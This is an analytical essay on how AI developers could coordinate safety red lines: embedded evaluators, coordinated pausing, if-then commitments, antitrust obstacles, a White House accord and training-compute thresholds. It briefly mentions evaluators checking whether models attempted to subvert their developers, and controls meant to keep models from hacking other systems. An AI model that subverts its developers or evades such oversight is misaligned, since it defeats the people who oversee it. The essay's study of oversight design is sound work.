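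Suppose the leading developers had promised to go no faster than twice the old rate. After eleven weeks on site, METR's estimate would have been right at that limit. If rivals treated any estimate above 2 as a breach, they would wrongly accuse a developer keeping exactly to the limit about half the time, and no agreement with the payoffs above could last under those conditions. If rivals instead waited until METR was sure, a developer could go well past the limit before they responded.

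Anthropic's reporting had already run into this problem. Brinsa notes that its public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

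The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

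If Anthropic's reason is sincere, this is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in a commercial setting, because evidence of how a company sped up its research also shows others how to do it. Safety findings seem easier to disclose. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from cases noted in the report, none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A line defined by what models do, or by whether a safeguard is in place, may therefore be easier to verify publicly than one defined by the pace of research.

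The date on which a model became available to most of a company's employees would suit a crisp line unusually well. Brinsa calls this date, in Anthropic's case, one of the most useful in the assessment. A model is either in general use inside a company or not, many people know which, and the date gives little help to a rival. Developers could commit to reporting the date within a week without publishing anything about how they trained the model.

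### The terms on which evaluators work

Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would have ongoing, "employee-like" access at every frontier company, so that they could report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

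An embedded evaluator can get around part of the trade-off by looking at everything and publishing only whether the company has kept to the line. Rivals then don't have to see the evidence themselves, as long as they trust the evaluator and the line is discrete enough for a short answer to be informative.

Trust in embedded evaluators depends largely on the terms they work under. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who have full editorial control and no significant other business with the company. It also calls for companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, protect evaluators from retaliation, and give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors. Companies could redact findings only temporarily, and only to protect things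 such as critical intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's rights to redact any non-public information and to refuse requests were much broader.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, as the assessment requires. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses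 to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

That last right is worth copying. A visible refusal is evidence of a breach, though, as in Iraq, it isn't proof. It would be even more useful if the parties agreed in advance on a short list of questions that no company may refuse to answer.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a design close to this, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify each one. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. A rival could act on that finding more easily than on a general report on the company's safety, provided both sides agree on what counts as an attempt. Goodfire's work will be less useful to rivals because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

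Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. It has few people, and its only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic chooses to allow, whereas a bank can't turn its supervisors away. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. METR is funded by donations, which removes one source of pressure, but its work still depends on companies for access and free use of models.

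These objections are strong against the bank comparison but weaker against a more modest role, in which METR reports what it saw and what it could not see. An evaluator that cannot stop anything can still raise q, as long as it can publicly report a breach or announce that the company has denied it access. The November report criticised Anthropic's redactions and disputed its choice of words, so METR was evidently willing to displease Anthropic at least once.

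Giving outside evaluators access also creates a new target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and in May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that works inside several rival companies will hold some of the most valuable secrets in the industry, so the agreement should cover the evaluator's own security.

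Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that American AI laboratories had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. That deadline is easy to check, because a company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't. But Chinese developers would have little reason to trust auditors chosen by American companies, and American developers would have little reason to trust auditors chosen in Beijing. A limit covering both countries would need joint teams, or each side would have to admit evaluators chosen by the other.

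## State what follows a crossing and make the promise public

Suppose an evaluator inside one company reports that the company has crossed the line. Every other developer must then decide whether to keep holding back, and its best choice depends on what it expects the rest to do. They face a new coordination problem, with less time and less trust than before. A drafter can prevent this problem by writing the response into the commitment.

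The right response depends on the kind of crossing. If a model turns out to have a dangerous capability, its developer may have done nothing wrong, and both it and the other developers need to take precautions. If a developer has broken a promise, the response has to penalize it. A commitment that prescribes the same response to both will either punish developers for honest reports or let them break promises without penalty.

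### Who declares a crossing, and how the response ends

The developer that crosses a line usually knows first, but it has the most reason to keep quiet. A rival will be more willing to report a crossing but may make false accusations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any participating state report a serious breach to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a participating state with a veto could bring the sanctions back alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The United States had tried this in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council replied that it no longer had the right. The drafters had planned the response carefully but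 had not settled whether a state that left the deal could still trigger it.

An automatic response is easier to believe than one that needs a fresh decision, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act when the time comes. But it also turns every false alarm into a real penalty. A vaguer promise can work if something else makes it believable. NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but each has to take only "such action as it deems necessary". American troops stationed in Europe have done much to make that promise believable. AI developers have nothing comparable, so they need to put more in writing.

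A penalty doesn't have to last forever to deter cheating. In the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 2 by cheating once, loses 2 in every round of renewed racing, and values each round at 0.8 times the one before. If the others always notice the cheating, two rounds of racing are enough to deter it, because the cheat loses 2.88 in present value, compared with only 1.6 from one round. If they notice only half the time, they need four rounds. Because the penalty ends after four rounds, the agreement can also recover from a false alarm. AI developers may find it harder to slow down again than the players in this game, since nobody can undo what was built during the race.

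A joint pause also needs a way to end, or developers will hesitate to trigger one. The text could let a pause lapse after 90 days unless a panel extends it, or keep it in force until the panel lifts it. Developers would sign the first version more readily, but the second is safer because a deadlocked panel would leave the pause in place.

### Promises that depend on others

An unconditional promise to hold back is simple but risky, because a party that holds back alone gets 0 in the stag hunt described earlier. Suppose instead that A promises to hold back only if B does, and can see what B is doing before B builds a lead. A then gets 4 if B holds back and 2 if B races. If A raced regardless, it would get 3 if B held back and 2 if B raced. A therefore loses nothing by making the conditional promise, however little it trusts B.

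Two such promises can still fail to produce restraint. If A and B each promise "I will hold back if you do", both can race without breaking their word. They need a rule that starts the commitment, such as a date and a quota of parties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it by then, and that condition was met. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 must be ratified by all 44 states on a list before it takes effect, and it still lacks ratification from nine of them. A quota lets willing parties begin without the most reluctant one, while requiring everyone on a list protects them from an outsider who would exploit their restraint. Only a few AI developers are close enough to the frontier to exploit a pause, so a drafter could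 list only those.

### Why the promise has to be public

The political scientist Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), explained public events from royal processions to television advertising by the common knowledge they create. Apple introduced its Macintosh in 1984 with an advertisement during the Super Bowl, one of the most watched broadcasts of the year in the United States. The Macintosh could not run programs written for other computers, so it was worth more to a buyer if many other people bought one too. Viewers learned about the computer and knew that millions of others had just learned about it too. Chwe found that companies selling such products tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and paid more per viewer to do so.

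A safety commitment is worth more to each party if the others adopt it. Posting it on a website lets anyone read it, but a rival can't be sure that anybody has read page 30. If the response to a crossing is on that page, the parties may have common knowledge of the line but only private knowledge of what happens if someone crosses it.

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues measured how announcements affect coordination. Players could choose a safe option worth 800 points whatever the other did, or a risky one worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risk was therefore worth taking only if a player was at least 80 percent sure her partner would take it too. Without communication, no pairs reached the better outcome in the later rounds. The share rose to 53 percent when one player could first announce a nonbinding choice, and to 91 percent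 when both could. Companies should therefore each announce both the line and their response to a crossing, ideally together at one event.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and that the administration did not plan to publish it. The participating companies may know the thresholds and know that the others know them, but everyone else, including Chinese developers and most of the companies' own employees, cannot tell when a company has crossed one.

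### A red line in Syria

Making a red line public does not help much if the speaker has not decided how to respond when it is crossed. In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The phrase "a whole bunch" was loose, but people understood him to mean the long-standing norm against any use of chemical weapons. He spoke of "enormous consequences" but did not say what they would be.

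By June 2013 the United States had concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale. In response, it promised the rebels military support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. Obama prepared to strike Syria. The British Parliament then voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama announced that he would ask Congress first. This surprised France, whose aircraft were ready. Congress looked likely to refuse. In September Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and by June 2014 Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tons of them.

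Critics, including Obama's former defence secretary Leon Panetta, thought the failure to strike had damaged American credibility. If a president could draw a line in public and then look for a way out, other governments had less reason to believe the next line. Obama told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that he was proud of his decision not to strike. His defenders argue that the threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than missiles could have destroyed. But Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. A sarin attack in 2017 killed more than 80 people. President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase within days, but a deadly chlorine attack followed a year later.

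The disarmament was an achievement, and the later attacks suggest that a prompt strike would not have settled the matter. But the line still worked badly as a means of coordination. Three allies agreed that Syria had crossed it, then took ten days to find out that they had different responses in mind. If they had agreed on a response in advance, Obama would have known about the obstacles in Parliament and Congress before he drew the line.

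### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), wrote out a response for AI developers in five steps.

1. Somebody tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. The tester could be the developer or an outside organisation.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it, and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
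3. The developer notifies its rivals, either directly, through a public statement or through a third party. They pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step improves everyone's incentives. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, so it has a reason not to look too closely for dangerous capabilities. If its rivals pause too, it has less to lose by being honest.

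Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes the other developers pause. In the weakest, they pause only because of public pressure. In the next, the developers agree beforehand to pause together. In another, they all hire the same auditor, who tests every company's models and tells all of them when one fails. The strongest version makes testing and pausing a legal duty. The shared auditor is the most attractive voluntary version because it settles who declares a crossing and doesn't leave that decision to the company with the most reason to hide it.

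The scheme is much vaguer about what triggers it. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. If OpenAI's model fails, Google will have a strong interest in concluding that its own is different. In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts thought that developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but developers could agree with this and still dispute which capabilities are dangerous enough. A drafter could replace "similar" with a list of models, updated whenever a company trains a new one, or with every model above a stated size.

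Coordinated pausing also means that one developer's false alarm stops every developer. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each model has a 2 percent chance of failing by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. The paper argues for a high threshold for this reason, but raising it makes the tests more likely to miss a dangerous model. A short automatic pause, during which a second team repeats the test, would reduce the damage from a false alarm.

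### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described a less demanding design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer names a capability threshold, which he calls a *tripwire*, and promises to have extra safeguards in place if a model reaches it. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should not release or keep the model, and it probably has to pause development when it expects a model to reach the tripwire soon.

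Here, only the developer whose model crosses the line has to respond. That makes the promise easy to make, but competitors without such a promise can overtake a developer that stops to build safeguards.

A great advantage of a conditional commitment is that parties who disagree about the danger can sign the same text. Someone who expects the capability within a year can sign because the safeguards will soon apply, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign because they expect to pay only for some tests. This agreement may not survive once the capability arrives, because the sceptic then discovers how burdensome the promise is and has a reason to dispute whether the model has reached the tripwire.

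The tests make such a dispute likely. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they could build and release the weapon. Testers therefore often use much easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these can't replace an expert adviser, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once tests show a model getting close to that ability, but the developers then need to agree on what counts as close.

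If-then commitments have spread widely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, made a general if-then commitment. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The pledge let each company choose its own thresholds. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

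Coordinated pausing has made much less progress. No group of developers appears to have promised publicly to stop when a rival's model fails a test, and some companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Even mutual testing has proved difficult to arrange. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

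A more modest proposal is for developers to set up a standing venue for emergencies, with named contacts, agreed procedures and regular exercises. Washington and Moscow had no such venue during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. They set up a direct line the following year. A venue wouldn't settle what developers should do after a crossing, but it would let each of them learn quickly what the others were doing. Their lawyers would object, though, because competitors would be discussing when they will release their products.

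### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A joint pause could look like such an agreement, since the companies would be agreeing not to make or sell their best products. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust law one of the main obstacles to their scheme.

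An appeal to safety may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that rivals could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The case for pausing an AI race is uncomfortably close to that argument. Courts are more lenient towards industry safety standards that leave companies free to compete in other ways, so agreeing on a test that each model must pass is probably legally safer than agreeing to halt.

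Conditional promises can carry an antitrust risk. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, told investors on a public call that the company would stop fighting for market share if its only major rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. No court ruled on the case, and a promise about safety differs from one about prices. Even so, a company's lawyers might well strike out "if the others do", the condition that lets the company offer restraint with little risk of losing ground to rivals.

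Companies have several ways to lower the antitrust risk. Each can adopt an if-then commitment on its own. They can let a third party notify the others, which Alaga and Schuett think would avoid some of the difficulties. They can jointly ask the government for a binding rule, because American law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, as it did for pandemic medical supplies in 2020, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Informal encouragement is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' tacit approval of a scheme gave its members no immunity.

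Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact but a much smaller one to a pause the government wants. The US government could remove the obstacle, but developers can't do so on their own.

### The White House Accord

Washington's main effort so far has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

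- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, though it leaves room for later laws.

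All four layers concern how a company looks for problems, and the only response to finding one is to fix it. The accord does not specify a result that would stop a training run or a release, and in September it had no deadlines either. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the other five signatories have no agreed role if the report is bad. A company could set up all four layers, release a model that its auditor considered unsafe, and argue that it was still working on the problem.

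The accord's defenders see self-regulation as its purpose. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". He also called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

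Research on coordination offers a better defence of the accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), and a single proposal from one source is a good way to get several parties to agree on the same terms. The executives then stood together in front of the cameras, so each knew that the others had promised the same thing. The accord also avoids the worst of the antitrust problem by not limiting anyone's output. But the promise they publicised contains little that the signatories can hold each other to, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing it.

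Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a White House task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents early. The leaders warned that late reports and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated", but they did not say how they would respond to them, and the task force has no statutory authority. The warning therefore has the same weakness as Obama's red line.

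In early December the six companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, Stan reports. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These dates are the crispest part of the accord, but nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish or said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The companies could fix much of this by agreeing on a date for each auditor to publish a finding and on what the other five will do if one company blocks publication.

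## Apply the tests to compute thresholds

The White House Accord sets no numerical thresholds for models. Several laws, however, use training compute to identify the most capable AI models, and one draft treaty uses it to define which models no one may train.

### The laws and a draft treaty

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by the end of that year California had adopted the same number in SB 53 and New York had adopted it in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union chose a lower number for its AI Act, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an even lower one for ordinary general-purpose models. In November 2025, researchers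 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would forbid large training runs.

| Rule | Line, in operations | What a developer above the line must do |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each such model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
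| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, under a new state office |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| EU guidelines | 10^23, if the model generates language, images or video | Document the model and follow copyright law |
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | Not train the model at all |

Only the draft treaty treats the threshold as a limit. Under the other rules, a developer may cross it but then takes on extra duties.

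Developers keep training a model after its main run, so each rule must specify how much of the later training counts. California and New York count all of it, including what Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning crosses both states' threshold in the second stage. The EU's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data.

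Many companies modify models that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know the original figure and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The American wording is less clear. It counts the original run together with any later training "applied to a preceding foundation model", in Davis Polk's summary. A strict reader could conclude that a start-up exceeds the threshold by lightly fine-tuning a free model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The draft treaty avoids this problem by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations on later training, regardless of who did the original run.

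### Counting the operations

There are two ways to estimate a model's training compute. The first uses the model's design. For each token of training text (a word or part of a word), the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

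training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

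The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and the length of the training run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take 9 million seconds, or about 104 days, to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers can use either method, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. An inspector with access to the developer's records can use one method to check the other.

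### Scoring the line

Powers of ten are salient because there are few of them. Engineers write compute in scientific notation, so 10^26 has only an exponent to remember. Someone who proposes 3 × 10^26 also has to explain why the multiplier isn't 2 or 4. A negotiator who retreats from 10^26 to 10^25 has an obvious place to stop. The Commission also revised its threshold for general-purpose models by a whole power of ten. Its working paper proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records, and the final version raised this to 10^23.

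Precedent also helps, because when legislators copy a number from an earlier law, they make it a more obvious choice for the next one. New York's legislature first passed a definition that combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million. The final version instead follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This isn't tacit coordination of the kind Schelling studied, since the governor negotiated the text with lawmakers who could read California's law.

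The two leading candidates are still 10^25 and 10^26, and developers care which one is chosen. A developer that plans to train a model at 3.6 × 10^25 will prefer the American threshold of 10^26. The United States and the European Union can keep different reporting rules, but a joint limit would need one number, and China has endorsed neither.

The wording of a compute threshold is more discrete than the boundary it draws. A total is either above 10^26 or it isn't, but a model at 9.9 × 10^25 hardly differs from one at 1.01 × 10^26. If developers' runs were spread evenly across the powers of ten from 10^25 to 10^27, only about 13 percent would be within 30 percent of the line, where honest estimates could easily fall on different sides. A binding limit would increase that share, as it did with cruisers. A drafter also has to define what counts as a single model. Suppose a company spends 7 ×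 10^25 on a first version and continues training it for two more releases, at 2 × 10^25 each. If all the earlier training counts, the third version crosses the American threshold after a fairly minor update.

Developers can verify training compute much more easily than outsiders can, because they can predict the number before a run begins and record it as they go. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to work out whether the rules cover their models. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who estimates the size of training runs from chips and prices, had put the main run for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had used less than 10^26. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov then halved the estimated number of chips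 and suggested that the company had used a different number format. Chips perform more operations per second in some formats than in others, so even someone with an exact chip count could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Counting chips can show that a party with few chips has kept to a compute limit, but not that a party with many has. With chips like those in the example above, anyone with fewer than about 8,000 can't complete a run of 10^26 within a year. A company with a million of them could do it in three days. Rivals therefore need an inspector inside that company, or training records that an inspector can rerun, to check whether it has kept to the limit.

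### Does the number still track danger?

A line can pass all three tests and still be in the wrong place. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using compute thresholds partly on the ground that compute tracks risk, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures how fast this happens. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so the researchers used a statistical model to put many tests and AI models on one scale, then compared the compute behind AI models that reached the same level at different times. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in one year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two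 and about 5 × 10^23 in three. The requirement would drop below the European line after 15 months and below the draft treaty's limit after about two and a half years.

These estimates depend on which models are in the sample, because a developer that wastes compute on one model makes the next one look very efficient. If the true rate were threefold a year, the same result would still need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years. The slower rate gives a drafter more time, but the threshold still becomes outdated.

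Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the American threshold of 10^26 operations may already miss several leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many used considerably less, even counting reinforcement learning and other later training. Nesov thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26.

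The consequences are more serious for a treaty than for a reporting law. backslashN was worried about Plan A, a proposal in which developers share their algorithmic advances openly because governments monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than the plan assumes, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to train them. With the same chips as before, a run of 10^26 takes about 8,000 chips for a year. After three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, an equally capable model would take about 37 chips for a year. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its authors hoped. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and guessed that a model as strong as the first version of Fable would still need about 10^26 even with the latest efficiency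 gains.

To address this problem, the draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But a restriction on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

### Capability that the count misses

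When the EU drafted its AI Act, the main run used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Developers now get much more of a model's capability in other ways.

One is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text. The training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 operations. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with less than a hundredth of the compute in the American threshold. The EU would also count the operations used to write the text, which come to 4 × 10^24 at two per parameter per token, but the total would still be less than half the European threshold.

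An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, according to the National Law Review, but California's definition, which New York then adopted, does not mention them. A developer could also distil a rival's model without permission, and then nobody could reliably add the two companies' compute together.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because American law counts its operations, but each one may add far more capability than an operation in the main training run. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from V3 mainly through reinforcement learning, and put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of the cost of training V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and coding, yet its total training compute remained well below both 10^25 and 10^26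 operations. Epoch AI found that scores on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is consistent with that shift causing the faster rise, but doesn't prove it.

The count itself also becomes less certain. Suppose a model makes ten attempts of equal length at a problem and learns from only the best one. Generating an attempt takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so generating all ten takes 20 operations per parameter for each token in the best one. Learning from that one takes 6 more. The total is 26 if the developer counts everything and 6 if it counts only the learning. California's definition doesn't specify which total to report, so two honest developers could report figures that differ by a factor of about four for the same reinforcement learning.

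After training, users can still get better results by letting the model work longer. The compute this takes is called *inference compute*, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. If someone has the 400-billion-parameter model make a thousand attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, the attempts take 8 × 10^19 operations. That is less than 1/400,000 of the compute used to train the model, yet it may be enough to solve a problem that the model almost always fails on the first try. The right threshold for a model therefore depends partly on how much its users can afford to spend on inference, which nobody knows when training begins.

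### Keep the number or change it

A compute threshold that never changes gradually stops marking anything important, but if the parties revise it to follow the technology, it loses much of what made it a focal point. To keep pace with sixfold annual efficiency gains, they would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every 15 months, reopening the argument each time.

They may also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year, many of them harmless by then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator with that many models to examine will want a higher threshold, while someone worried about efficient but dangerous models will want a lower one, and both are responding to real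 changes in the technology.

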